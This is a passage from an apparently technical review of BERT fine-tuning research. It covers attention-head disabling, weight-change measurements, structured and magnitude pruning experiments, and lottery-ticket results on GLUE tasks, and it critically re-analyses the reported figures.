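The comparison does not establish their conclusion that pretrained BERT contains linguistic knowledge that helps with these tasks, because the models that started from random weights mostly failed to train. The conclusion may well be true. On MRPC, a model that started from random weights had an F1 of 81.2 out of 100, which is what a model gets by calling every pair a paraphrase. On QQP, its F1 was zero, so it never correctly identified a matching pair. These models clearly learned something only on MNLI and SST-2. The usual three passes over the data may be too few to train a model from scratch, even if they are enough to adapt a pretrained one.

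The result fits all three accounts of fine-tuning. Random weights lack any mechanisms that pretraining built, but they may also lack the scale and arrangement that make training easy. Wu, Li and Liang's later experiment with redrawn weights suggests that scale alone can explain part of such a gap.

The scores without fine-tuning are even weaker evidence of what the pretrained model contains, because the output layer still has its random initial values. Accuracy near chance is expected whatever is in the layers below. Radiya-Dixit and Wang (2020), in *How fine can fine-tuning be?*, trained only the output layer on MRPC, with the rest of BERT frozen, and the model still classified every pair as a paraphrase. That suggests the task requires some change inside BERT, but the output layer may have had too little training. They appear to have used the small learning rate normally used for the whole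 model, and three passes over MRPC take only 345 training steps.

### Making attention uniform

Kovaleva and colleagues then tested how much the attention patterns matter to the fine-tuned models. They disabled a head by replacing all its attention weights with $1/L$, so that every token attended equally to all tokens. This is milder than setting the head's output to zero, as Michel and colleagues did, because the head still passes on an average of all the tokens. The test therefore measures only whether the model needs the head's learned pattern.

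On every task, disabling some heads improved the score. The largest gain from disabling a single head ranged from 0.1 points on STS-B, where the model rates how similar two sentences are, to 1.2 points on MRPC. On MRPC and RTE, disabling a head chosen at random raised the score on average. Disabling all 12 heads in the first layer raised accuracy on RTE by 3.2 points, but disabling a layer lowered accuracy by up to 0.2 points on QNLI and MNLI.

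The 3.2-point gain on RTE is less impressive than it looks, because it amounts to about nine more correct answers on a validation set of 277 sentence pairs and was the best result among 12 layers on seven tasks. The very small losses on QNLI and MNLI are better evidence that the models can do without some of their attention patterns, because those validation sets have thousands of examples.

A similar test helps assess whether fine-tuned BERT uses linguistic structure it learned in pretraining. Kovaleva and colleagues looked for heads in the pretrained model that link a word to its semantic roles, such as "sell" to the buyer and the goods. They used 473 short sentences from FrameNet, a database that labels these roles, and excluded sentences where the linked words were adjacent. Two of the 144 heads stood out, with average attention weights of 0.201 and 0.209 on the linked words. In "He was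 becoming agitated", for example, both heads attended strongly from "agitated" to "he".

Disabling either head did not lower accuracy on any of the tasks. Kovaleva and colleagues inferred that fine-tuned BERT does not rely on this information. But they disabled the heads one at a time, which weakens the inference because the two heads have similar functions and either could have compensated for the loss of the other.

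The models for STS-B and RTE both relied on two heads in the lower layers, head 12 in layer 2 and head 1 in layer 4, which gave high weights to words that appeared in both sentences. Comparing two sentences word by word is a reasonable way to judge similarity or entailment. Since attention in the lower layers changed little, these heads probably did the same thing before fine-tuning, which would favour the reuse account. But Kovaleva and colleagues do not report checking these heads' attention maps in the pretrained model.

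### What a head passes on

An attention map leaves out the value and output matrices. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, separated their effect from that of the attention weights by writing a head's output as

$$\mathrm{Att}_h(\mathbf{x},q)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i f(x_i),\qquad f(x)=W_o^h W_v^h x$$

leaving out the bias terms. A token contributes a vector of length $\lVert\alpha_i f(x_i)\rVert$, so a large attention weight can have little effect if the transformed vector $f(x_i)$ is short.

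Kobayashi and colleagues measured attention weights and the lengths of the transformed vectors in pretrained BERT-base on 992 Wikipedia passages. For the separator token, the rank correlation between the two was −0.69, so the heads that gave it the most weight tended to transform it into the shortest vectors. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06. The researchers take this as support for an earlier hypothesis that a head attends to the separator when it has nothing useful to add. On this view, many of the vertical patterns come from heads that contribute very little.

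Comparing attention maps before and after fine-tuning can understate how much a head's output changes, because the maps leave out the lengths of the vectors being weighted. Suppose a token gives 0.9 of its attention to the separator and 0.1 to one noun, and after fine-tuning it gives the 0.1 to a different noun. The cosine similarity between the two rows is 0.99, so the head appears almost unchanged. But if the nouns' transformed vectors have length 1 and the separator's has length 0.1, the separator contributes 0.09 and the noun 0.10. Measured this way, more than half of the head's output for that token now comes from a different noun.

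Sun and Marasović addressed part of this problem by removing the portion of the attention weights that has no effect. If the input has more tokens than a head's value vectors have dimensions (64 in BERT-base), some combinations of attention weights cancel out when multiplied by the value vectors. Writing $A$ for the attention map and $V$ for the matrix of value vectors, they split the map into two parts:

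$$A=A^{\parallel}+A^{\perp},\qquad A^{\parallel}V=0,\qquad AV=A^{\perp}V$$

Only $A^{\perp}$, the effective attention, influences the output. Using it instead of the full attention weights reduced the share of purely vertical maps on MRPC from 32% to 13% and raised the share of block maps from 3% to 26%. The pattern shares that Kovaleva and colleagues reported therefore depend partly on weights that don't affect the output. The last two layers still changed most during fine-tuning when measured with effective attention, so that result does not come from those weights.

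Even effective attention leaves out most of what the value and output matrices do. Kobayashi and colleagues left fine-tuned BERT to future work, so we can't tell from their measurements how often fine-tuning changes a head's output without changing its attention map.

### How far the weights move

Radiya-Dixit and Wang, who also trained BERT by masking its weights, fine-tuned BERT-base on eight GLUE tasks and measured how much the weight matrices in its attention layers changed from their pretrained values. One measure was angular distance, which treats each matrix as a vector and gives the angle between the pretrained and fine-tuned vectors as a fraction of 180 degrees. Two unrelated matrices are at right angles, a distance of 0.5. The measured distances ranged from 0.001 on RTE to 0.027 on MNLI, or from about 0.2 to 5 degrees.

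A second measure, based on the sum of the absolute differences between weights, gave similar results. It ranged from 0.1 to 3.3 for fine-tuning, compared with 17 to 20 between two sets of random weights.

The value and output matrices changed considerably more than the query and key matrices. Attention maps depend on the query and key matrices, so comparing the maps focuses on the weights that changed least.

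Attention maps and the query and key matrices need not change together, because a map also depends on the vectors entering the layer, which changes in lower layers alter. This may help explain why attention changes most in the top layers even though the weights of the upper layers moved less than those of the lower layers by angular distance. By the sum of absolute differences, the upper layers' weights moved more.

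The distance also depends on how long training lasts. RTE took 234 training steps and MNLI took 36,816. Across the eight tasks, the distance grew roughly with the square root of the number of steps, as it would in a random walk. MNLI's greater distance may therefore be due as much to its larger dataset as to any greater need to change the model.

### Why a small distance can matter

Two matrices separated by a small angle can still differ noticeably in function, because the change can be concentrated on a few directions. For example, a 768-by-768 matrix whose entries are independent random numbers of typical size $\sigma$ has an overall size (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) of $768\sigma$. Its strength is spread over many directions, so it turns an input vector of length 1 into an output of length only about $\sqrt{768}\,\sigma\approx 28\sigma$.

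The largest change that Radiya-Dixit and Wang report is 5 degrees. Rotating the matrix that far requires a change of about 8.5% of its size, or $65\sigma$. If the whole change acts on a single input direction, it adds a vector of length $65\sigma$ to the output for that direction, more than twice the length of the original output. If the change is spread evenly across input directions, it alters each output by only about 8.5%. Real changes probably fall between these extremes, but the angular distance does not show how concentrated they are.

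The limit is much tighter at the smallest distance, 0.001, where even a fully concentrated change adds at most about 9% to the output of such a matrix. But the model has many matrices, and small changes in successive layers can add up.

The loss may also be unusually sensitive near the pretrained weights. *Sparse is Enough in Fine-tuning Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2023) finds that the loss varies much more sharply around pretrained weights than around random ones, which suggests that a few directions account for most of the change. The loss can be smooth along the path that fine-tuning takes and steep in other directions, so this finding need not contradict the wide, smooth basin that Hao and colleagues plotted along that path in 2019.

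### How the layers' outputs change

Each layer's output vectors reflect changes in all of its weights, including those in the feed-forward block. Merchant and colleagues compared these vectors by taking 5,000 tokens and calculating the similarity between every pair in both the pretrained and fine-tuned models. The correlation between the two sets of similarities measures how well fine-tuning preserved the relations between tokens.

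For MNLI, the correlation was still 0.84 in the second-to-last layer. For SQuAD, where the model finds the answer to a question in a passage, the vectors stayed close to those of the pretrained model up to layer 7 and then diverged sharply. Fine-tuning on either task changed less of the network than fine-tuning on dependency parsing did.

These figures come from Wikipedia sentences, which resemble BERT's pretraining text. The MNLI and SQuAD models differed considerably more from pretrained BERT when Merchant and colleagues tested them on sentences from their own tasks. A comparison on general text therefore understates how much fine-tuning changes the model's processing of text from its own task.

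Hao and colleagues' 2020 study of BERT-large shows more directly that attention maps don't reveal every change. The outputs of the middle layers changed noticeably, but their attention did not. Because changes in lower layers could have affected those outputs, Hao and colleagues also restored the pretrained weights of one layer at a time in the fine-tuned model. Restoring any of the lowest 11 layers had little effect on the model's final vectors, while restoring a middle or upper layer had a larger effect. This suggests that the middle layers' own weights had changed in ways that mattered to the output.

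Kovaleva and colleagues attributed the gain from fine-tuning to the last two layers, because attention changed most there. Freezing experiments support only part of this. Merchant and colleagues froze BERT from the bottom up and found that accuracy on MNLI did not drop much until they froze the last two layers too, so changing only the top of the model is nearly enough. But when Radiya-Dixit and Wang froze just the last two layers and trained the rest, the F1 score on MRPC fell only from 89.4 to 88.8, less than the variation between runs. They report similar patterns on other GLUE tasks.

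The top layers can therefore supply most of the change that a task needs, but so can other layers. Merchant and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning changes the top layers most because the training signal starts at the output and may weaken on its way down. Large changes in the last two layers may thus reflect how training works rather than where the model has to perform the task.

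## Pruning whole heads and layers: good, random and bad subnetworks

Fine-tuning can succeed with some of BERT's layers frozen. In 2020, Prasanna and colleagues deleted whole heads and feed-forward blocks, then trained what was left. Some of their subnetworks kept the parts that mattered most to the fine-tuned model, and others kept as many as possible of the parts that mattered least. The two kinds often performed similarly after retraining, which explains the study's title, "When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning".

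### The procedure

Prasanna and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on all nine GLUE tasks, five times per task, with a different random output layer each time. To choose what to prune, they used the importance score that Michel and colleagues had developed for heads and extended it to feed-forward blocks by giving each block an on-off variable too. For each of the 45 fine-tuned models, the procedure was as follows:

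1. Calculate the scores of all heads and blocks on the task's development set, the labelled examples that GLUE provides for checking a model during development.
2. Switch off the lowest-scoring 10% of heads and the lowest-scoring block, then test the model on the same development set.
3. Repeat while the model keeps at least 90% of its original performance, then try to remove more heads alone and more blocks alone.
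4. Reset the surviving weights, apart from the word-piece embeddings, to their values in θ0. Give the output layer the same random values as before and fine-tune again with the mask fixed.

Performance means accuracy on seven of the tasks. On CoLA and STS-B, it means a correlation between the model's answers and the correct ones, which is about zero for random guessing.

The procedure failed on WNLI, the task with contradictory development examples. The full model scored 0.34, while a model that always gives the most common answer scores 0.56. Pruning therefore raised the score, and in four of the five runs it removed every head. The results below exclude WNLI unless otherwise noted.

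On the other tasks, the subnetworks kept between 67 heads (SST-2) and 95 (MNLI) on average, along with 7 to 11 of the 12 feed-forward blocks. Prasanna and colleagues report the subnetworks' sizes as 47–65% of the model's weights. This makes the pruning look more severe than it was, because the total appears to include the word-piece embeddings, which they did not prune. The MNLI subnetwork has 95 heads and about 8.4 blocks, or about 58 million weights. That is 55% of the model by their count but 69% of the weights in the full model's heads and blocks.

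### Results after retraining

Prasanna and colleagues compared three kinds of subnetwork:

- A good subnetwork contains the heads and blocks that survived pruning.
- A random subnetwork has the same size, but its parts are a random sample from the whole model.
- A bad subnetwork contains parts that pruning removed. Where these were too few to match the good subnetwork's size, the researchers added randomly chosen parts of the good one.

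The table gives the average scores over five runs after retraining from θ0.

| Task | Full model | Good | Random | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| QNLI | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| QQP | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| SST-2 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| MRPC | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| RTE | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| CoLA | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
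| STS-B | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.61 |

The random subnetworks scored higher than the good ones or within 0.02 of them on five tasks, and 0.05 to 0.09 lower on QNLI, CoLA and MRPC. The bad subnetworks matched the good ones on MNLI, SST-2 and RTE but were clearly worse on the rest. Training them for six passes over the data instead of three did not help.

Some of these scores don't show that a subnetwork learned its task. On MRPC, the random and bad subnetworks score 0.68, the same as a model that calls every pair a paraphrase. On RTE, always giving the more common answer scores 0.53 and the full model reaches only 0.63, which leaves little room for differences between subnetworks. The good subnetworks score below the full model on every task, so they are not winning tickets in the strict sense.

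Some of the averages may be low because of a single failed run. The random subnetworks for CoLA averaged 0.42 with a standard deviation of 0.23, which is what four runs at about 0.52 and one near zero would produce. The MRPC figures (0.68, with a standard deviation of 0.21) would fit four runs at 0.77 and one at about 0.3, roughly what a model scores if it calls no pair a paraphrase. If so, random subnetworks usually did as well as good ones on these two tasks too, but occasionally failed to train.

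BERT is known for failed fine-tuning runs on small datasets. Prasanna and colleagues attribute them to a poor match between the pretrained model and the randomly initialized output layer. They argue that good subnetworks are more reliable because each was found using the same output layer it later trained with. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) instead attributes failed runs to gradients that become too small to train the model. Its loss plots for RTE, MRPC and CoLA show the failed runs settling in a separate valley where the training loss is too high. Under either explanation, an occasional failure does not mean that the subnetwork lacked the information the task required.

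### How bad the bad subnetworks can be

The good and bad subnetworks had many parts in common. Suppose a model has 100 parts and the good subnetwork keeps 60. Only 40 parts are left, so a bad subnetwork of the same size needs another 20 from the good one, a third of its total. In general, if the good subnetwork keeps a fraction $p$ of the parts, and $p$ is more than half, the good parts make up at least this fraction of the bad subnetwork:

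$$\frac{2p-1}{p}$$

The overlap was often larger than a third. For MNLI, pruning removed only 49 of the 144 heads on average, so a bad subnetwork with 95 heads had to share 46 of them (48%) with the good one. CoLA was an extreme case, since its good subnetworks kept 10.8 of the 12 feed-forward blocks on average, and a bad subnetwork with as many blocks had to share about 9.6 of them. For SST-2, the good and bad subnetworks didn't have to share any heads, but nearly half of their blocks had to be the same.

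In an earlier version of the study, Prasanna and colleagues also tested the exact complement of each good subnetwork. They report that these complements did worse than the bad subnetworks in the table and scored almost zero on CoLA. The complements were also smaller, so the result doesn't show whether they lacked the right parts or had too few.

A further experiment avoids both problems. For each task, Prasanna and colleagues built a small subnetwork from the "super-survivors", the heads and blocks that survived pruning in all five runs. They built a bad subnetwork of the same size from the parts least likely to survive, and a random one from the remaining parts. For MNLI, each subnetwork had about a quarter of the model's weights. After retraining, the super-survivors scored 0.76, the random parts 0.75 and the bad parts 0.77. Three separate portions of BERT could learn MNLI about equally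 well, which is the study's best evidence for the claim in its title.

In small subnetworks, however, the choice of parts can matter a great deal for some tasks. On STS-B, the super-survivors were only 24 heads and one feed-forward block, about 10% of the model, yet they reached a correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.12 for the random subnetwork and 0.13 for the bad one. On QNLI, the super-survivors scored 0.83 and the bad subnetwork 0.57. Prasanna and colleagues emphasise that the choice made little difference on six of the nine tasks, but those six include WNLI, as well as RTE and MRPC, where all three subnetworks scored close to what a constant answer would get.

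### The development set and the 90% threshold

Prasanna and colleagues used the development set both to choose the masks and to test the subnetworks, because GLUE's test labels are not public. This makes the good subnetworks look better than they would on new data, especially on RTE, which has only 277 development examples. Retraining does not remove this advantage, because the mask was still chosen using those examples. The bad subnetworks are at a disadvantage because they keep the parts that were least useful on the same examples, which makes their good scores on MNLI and SST-2 more convincing. Prasanna and colleagues say they wanted to find the best and worst parts for particular data and don't expect the subnetworks to generalise.

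The 90% threshold is also stricter on some tasks than on others. On SST-2, accuracy can fall from 0.93 to 0.84, which more than doubles the error rate. On RTE, it can fall from 0.63 to 0.57. Since a constant answer scores 0.53, the threshold allows the model to lose nearly two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. On CoLA, where guessing scores zero, the model can lose only a tenth of its advantage. This may be one reason the good subnetworks for CoLA were the largest. A stricter threshold would leave larger subnetworks, which would probably come closer to the full model after retraining but would also force more overlap between the good and bad subnetworks.

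### Magnitude pruning and other comparisons

Prasanna and colleagues repeated the experiment with magnitude pruning, removing the smallest 10% of weights at a time until performance fell to 90%. The retrained good subnetworks came within 0.02 of the full model on all eight tasks, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' magnitude-pruning results. The random and bad subnetworks did much worse. The next table shows average scores across the eight tasks; the full model's average is about 0.82.

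| Subnetwork | Structured, before retraining | Structured, after | Magnitude, before retraining | Magnitude, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Random | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Bad | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.51 |

With structured pruning, retraining narrows the performance gap between good and random subnetworks from 0.15 to 0.03. A head's importance in the fine-tuned model therefore doesn't reliably show whether another head could have been trained to do the same job. With magnitude pruning, a gap of 0.19 remains even after retraining, so the title "When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning" is accurate only for structured pruning.

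Random structured pruning leaves every surviving head whole, so each one can still do what it learned in pretraining if its input has not changed too much. But random magnitude masks delete about half of the weights inside every head and block.

The bad subnetworks from magnitude pruning have an additional handicap because they consist mainly of the smallest weights. If the weights in a matrix follow a normal distribution centered on zero, the smaller half by magnitude accounts for only about 7% of the sum of squares. Keeping only that half reduces the matrix's norm to about 27% of its original value (the square root of 0.07). These subnetworks could therefore train poorly because their outputs are too weak, as well as because they have lost learned mechanisms.

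To judge how bad the bad subnetworks were, Prasanna and colleagues compared them with two BiLSTMs, an older and simpler kind of network that reads a sentence in both directions. One used GloVe, which gives each word a fixed vector, and the other used ELMo, whose word vectors depend on the rest of the sentence. They also tested a BERT with random initial weights and a random structured mask of the same size as the bad subnetwork's. The comparisons use averages over all nine tasks, including WNLI.

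| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| BiLSTM with ELMo | 0.68 |
| Bad subnetwork, structured pruning | 0.67 |
| BiLSTM with GloVe | 0.66 |
| Random weights, random structured mask | 0.52 |
| Bad subnetwork, magnitude pruning | 0.51 |
| Always the commonest answer | 0.42 |

The structured bad subnetworks matched a respectable ELMo-based model from just before BERT, but that model also benefited from pretraining, since ELMo's vectors come from a language model. The comparison with random weights is more informative because only the initial weights differ. Prasanna and colleagues conclude from the 0.15 difference that even the worst selection of pretrained parts "still contains a lot of useful information".

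Most of the difference comes from four tasks. Compared with random weights, the bad subnetwork gained 0.46 on STS-B, 0.40 on CoLA and 0.17 each on MNLI and QNLI, but only 0.07 on SST-2 and 0.03 on QQP. These gains show that the pretrained weights help, but some of the 0.15 difference could come from the scale of those weights alone. There was no control to rule this out, like the redrawn weights that Wu, Li and Liang later used.

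### Pruning heads with and without feed-forward blocks

In an appendix, Prasanna and colleagues also pruned only the heads, keeping all the feed-forward blocks, and then only the blocks, keeping all the heads. Averaged over the nine tasks, about 58 of the 144 heads survived when they pruned only heads, compared with 76 when they pruned both. Of the 12 blocks, an average of 6.8 survived when they pruned only blocks, compared with 7.8 when they pruned both. Pruning both still produced smaller subnetworks overall.

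The published text describes this difference as 22% versus 49% of heads remaining, which is easy to misread. According to the earlier version, these are the shares of heads that survived in more than half of the tasks. In an average task, 41% of heads survived when only heads were pruned and 53% survived when both were pruned.

Prasanna and colleagues infer that heads and blocks interact, with the model relying more on its heads when it has fewer blocks. That is plausible, but the result would probably be similar without any interaction. The two kinds of pruning share one limit on lost performance, so removing a block leaves less room to remove heads. Detecting an interaction would require measuring whether the performance loss from removing a head and a block together differs from the sum of the separate losses.

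The appendix also makes the results easier to compare with those of Michel and colleagues, who removed 40–60% of BERT's heads without noticeable loss. Prasanna and colleagues removed an average of 59% when they pruned heads alone, but they accepted a 10% loss in performance and included WNLI, where pruning does not really hurt performance.

### Which heads survive

If good subnetworks owe their performance to particular linguistic knowledge, the same heads should survive each time the experimenter repeats the fine-tuning. Prasanna and colleagues tested this with Fleiss' kappa, which compares the average agreement between runs, $P$, with the agreement expected by chance, $P_e$:

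$$\kappa=\frac{P-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

Kappa is one for identical masks and zero for chance agreement. Across the tasks it ranged from 0.15 to 0.32. Suppose each run keeps 60% of the heads. Two runs would agree by chance on $0.6^2+0.4^2=52\%$ of them. A kappa of 0.15 to 0.32 raises this to between 59% and 67%, so the output layer's random seed had a large influence on which heads survived. (The study also reports a Cochran's Q test, but that test compares how many heads survive in each run, not whether they are the same heads.)

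The instability arose because most heads had similarly low importance scores at each pruning step, so small differences between runs could decide which ones to remove. Prasanna and colleagues suggest that the scores may be similar either because most heads are redundant, in which case almost any selection contains the same information, or because the score is too insensitive to detect how the heads differ.

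A minority of heads survived much more consistently. For MNLI, 40 heads survived all five runs, compared with about 18 expected if each run had kept a random 66% of the heads. For SST-2, 19 heads survived all five runs, compared with about 3 expected by chance. *Picking the Underused Heads* (2023) describes a similar mixture in BART-large, a related transformer. Head importance scores varied with the random seed and the learning rate, but some heads consistently scored high or low.

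Kovaleva and colleagues had found that two of the most durable heads, head 1 in layer 4 and head 12 in layer 2, attended to words that appeared in both sentences of STS-B and RTE examples. In the survival maps from Prasanna and colleagues, the layer 4 head survived 39 of the 40 runs on the eight tasks, more than any other head, and the layer 2 head survived 37. This supports the reuse account, which predicts that several tasks draw on the same useful heads. But both heads also survived every run on CoLA, which has only one sentence per example, so they must do more than compare sentences.

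Pruning removed somewhat more heads from the upper layers. On average, it kept about seven of the 12 heads in the first layer but only five in layers 10 and 11, even though fine-tuning changes attention most in the top layers. *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* (2025) argues that upper heads are also less important in large language models, because the tokens' vectors become so similar in the upper layers that attention is almost uniform. The BERT figures allow only a rough comparison between layers, since the importance scores are normalised within each layer.

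### Overlap between tasks

The good subnetworks for different tasks shared more heads than chance would predict, but not many more. Prasanna and colleagues point out that MRPC and QQP, which both involve paraphrases, shared 52 heads on average, while MRPC and MNLI shared 64. They conclude that the overlap does not depend on the type of task.

Much of that difference comes from the sizes of the subnetworks. MRPC kept about 89 heads and QQP about 78, so two random selections of those sizes would share $89\times78/144\approx48$ heads on average. MNLI kept 95, so its expected overlap with MRPC is 59. Both pairs therefore exceed chance by about four or five heads. The paraphrase tasks do not appear to share a special set of heads, and the overlap between MRPC and MNLI is not unexpectedly large.

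*Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) reports a stronger relationship between tasks. It scores each head by how much its attention contributes to the model's decision, and the scores correlated strongly between datasets for similar tasks. Both findings can be correct, because a correlation between scores depends heavily on the few heads with very high values, whereas a survival mask also depends on how the many low-scoring heads are ranked. If that ranking is mostly noise, masks can differ widely even when the most important heads are the same.

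### Survival and linguistic attention

Prasanna and colleagues next asked whether the super-survivors were the heads most likely to carry linguistic information. They used a small image classifier to sort the attention maps for 100 examples from each task into the five patterns that Kovaleva and colleagues identified. They treated the heterogeneous pattern, which varies with the input, as potentially linguistic. They also classified maps that account for the length of the vectors each head passes on, as Kobayashi and colleagues recommended.

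A head's survival in all five runs was almost uncorrelated with heterogeneous attention (0.015 for ordinary maps and 0.025 for the adjusted ones). The classifier's errors (F1 scores of 0.81 and 0.74) would weaken any real correlation, but would not reduce a strong one to nearly zero.

Earlier work measured how common each attention pattern was, but only after fine-tuning. In the same analysis, Prasanna and colleagues also classified attention maps from the pretrained model and found that the proportions changed little with fine-tuning.

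The near-zero correlation appears to contradict Voita and colleagues, who found that the heads with identifiable functions survived longest in translation models. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a function. Voita and colleagues included positional heads, which attend to a neighbouring word. The BERT study classified the diagonal pattern of these heads as non-linguistic, although for most tasks 30–40% of the super-survivors' adjusted maps were diagonal. Word order matters in English, so a head that tracks neighbouring words may be useful even though its pattern is simple.

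The pruning methods also differ, since Prasanna and colleagues chose their masks with the weights fixed, while Voita and colleagues kept training. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) suggests that experiments tend to find little connection between importance and interpretability when they hold the other heads fixed, and a closer connection when all the heads can adapt during pruning. But if a head changed during pruning, its final function is weak evidence about why the original model needed it.

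Attention patterns are an indirect measure of linguistic knowledge, because several heads together could encode a relation that none of them shows individually. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) also cautions that people can deliberately manipulate explanations based on attention. The BERT result is evidence against the idea that pruning keeps heads because each one has a visible linguistic function, but it provides little evidence about knowledge spread across many heads.

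### Easy tasks and favourable loss surfaces

Prasanna and colleagues thought the bad subnetworks might have succeeded either because they contained linguistic knowledge or because GLUE was easy enough for any sufficiently large model to learn. They considered the second explanation more likely, because even the good subnetworks were unstable and did not preferentially include potentially linguistic heads. They also suggested that BERT's success might have more to do with "optimization surfaces" than with specific linguistic knowledge, which is close to the starting-point account.

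The instability is weaker evidence for this view than it seems. Different runs should keep the same heads if BERT stored each piece of knowledge in only one head, but if many heads held overlapping knowledge, different selections could all work and the masks would vary, as they did. Easy tasks may explain the results on SST-2 and QQP, where a pruned BERT with random weights did nearly as well as the bad subnetwork, but they can't explain the results on CoLA, where the same random model scored zero.

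The argument about optimisation rests on the loss landscapes that Hao and colleagues plotted in 2019. A model's loss depends on hundreds of millions of weights, so they plotted it along only two directions:

$$f(\alpha,\beta)=\mathcal{J}(\theta_0+\alpha\,\delta_1+\beta\,\delta_2),\qquad \delta_1=\theta_1-\theta_0,\quad \delta_2=\theta_2-\theta_0$$

Here $\mathcal{J}$ is the training loss on the task, and $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the weights after training on that task and on another one, respectively. The point $(0,0)$ is the starting model and $(1,0)$ is the trained one. Hao and colleagues rescaled $\delta_2$ to the length of $\delta_1$ and calculated the loss on a 40-by-40 grid, with both coordinates from −4 to 4. They did this for BERT-large on MNLI, RTE, SST-2 and MRPC, then repeated it for models that started from random weights and trained for 8 or 16 passes over the data instead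 of 3 to 5.

The plots show a smoother path and a wider minimum for the pretrained weights, and they show that the model trained on MRPC from random weights had to cross a region of higher loss. In a wide minimum, moderate changes to the weights do little harm, and other researchers have linked such minima to better performance on new data. When Hao and colleagues continued fine-tuning the pretrained model on MRPC for another 20 passes, it stayed near its original solution and its error rate barely changed.

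The unit of distance in these plots is the length of each model's own training path, which affects how wide a minimum looks. Fine-tuning moves BERT's weights only a short way. If training from random weights moves them further, a basin that looks wide for the pretrained model could be narrow in absolute terms. Hao and colleagues also plotted the loss along $\delta_1$ alone with normalised axes, and the pretrained model's minimum still looked flatter, but two directions are a tiny sample of the possible ones.

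Useful mechanisms in the pretrained weights could also produce a favourable landscape, and an experiment by Hao and colleagues on the same fine-tuned models gives some support to this explanation. They reset eight of the 24 layers at a time to their pretrained weights, without further training.

| Task | Fine-tuned accuracy (%) | Lowest 8 layers reset | Middle 8 reset | Top 8 reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
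| MNLI | 86.5 | 86.7 | 84.7 | 32.9 |
| RTE | 75.5 | 73.3 | 70.0 | 47.3 |
| SST-2 | 94.0 | 93.7 | 93.1 | 59.3 |
| MRPC | 90.2 | 88.0 | 80.2 | 78.2 |

On MNLI and SST-2, resetting the lowest eight layers to their pretrained weights hurt performance only slightly. If pretraining had only made those layers easy to train, the reset should have done more damage. Resetting the top layers reduced accuracy on MNLI to about chance, so the model did need the changes fine-tuning made to those layers.

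Prasanna and colleagues end by asking whether pretraining on something other than language could produce an equally favourable landscape. They cite an experiment in which training a recurrent network on music helped it learn to model language. Experiments that pretrain on scrambled text test this more directly, because they remove much of the linguistic structure but keep the words.

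## Pruning individual weights: winning tickets that depend on the mask

Random selections of BERT's heads and feed-forward blocks often learn a task about as well as carefully chosen ones, but random selections of individual weights do much worse than carefully chosen weights. The main evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who searched BERT-base for winning tickets on the nine GLUE tasks, on SQuAD and on masked-word prediction, the main task in BERT's pretraining. They found a ticket for every task, and on most tasks a random mask of the same size scored far lower.

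### Iterative magnitude pruning

Earlier research on lottery tickets had found that many small cuts, with retraining in between, lead to smaller winning tickets than one large cut. Chen and colleagues therefore used iterative magnitude pruning:

1. Start from the pretrained weights θ0 with a mask that keeps everything.
2. Fine-tune the remaining weights on the task for the full number of steps.
3. Remove the 10% of the remaining weights with the smallest absolute values, ranking weights across the whole network.
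4. Reset the surviving weights to their values in θ0 and return to step 2, until the mask reaches the target sparsity.

Because each round removes 10% of what is left, the sparsity after $n$ rounds is

$$s_n = 1-0.9^n$$

Twelve rounds give a sparsity of 71.8%, and 22 rounds give 90.2%. Every round includes a complete fine-tuning run, so finding a 70% mask for MNLI takes 36 passes over the training data before the ticket itself is trained. Prasanna and colleagues used a version of magnitude pruning that takes less compute. They fine-tuned the model once and made all their cuts to that trained model.

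### Tickets and controls

The table gives results at the highest sparsity where Chen and colleagues found a ticket. Scores are accuracy in percent, except for CoLA (a correlation multiplied by 100) and SQuAD (F1).

| Task | Sparsity | Full model | Ticket | Random mask | Ticket's mask, random weights | Ticket's mask, shuffled pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 70% | 82.4 | 82.6 | 67.5 | 61.0 | 70.1 |
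| QQP | 90% | 90.2 | 90.0 | 76.3 | 77.0 | 79.2 |
| QNLI | 70% | 89.1 | 88.9 | 61.9 | 60.5 | 62.0 |
| SST-2 | 60% | 92.1 | 91.9 | 83.1 | 80.2 | 82.6 |
| CoLA | 50% | 54.5 | 53.8 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| SQuAD | 40% | 88.1 | 87.7 | 31.8 | 18.6 | 24.2 |

They also report a winning ticket at 90% sparsity for WNLI, but this means little because even the full model does no better on that task than always giving the same answer.

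A subnetwork counted as a ticket if the full model's score was within one standard deviation of the subnetwork's. When Chen and colleagues instead required the ticket to equal or beat the full model, the highest sparsity at which they found one fell from 90% to 70% on QQP, from 70% to 50% on QNLI and from 40% to 20% on SQuAD, but stayed at 70% on MNLI. The number of weights a task needs therefore depends partly on how large a drop in score is acceptable.

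Replacing the ticket's mask with a random one lowers MNLI accuracy by 15 points. Keeping the mask but replacing the pretrained weights with random ones lowers it by almost 22, to 61.0%. Kovaleva and colleagues had already got 61.0% by fine-tuning an unpruned BERT from random weights, so one would expect a loss of this size from throwing away pretraining, with or without pruning, and the second control reveals little about the mask. The random mask on pretrained weights scores only 6.5 points above 61.0%, so deleting 70% of BERT's weights at random destroys most of pretraining's benefit on this task.

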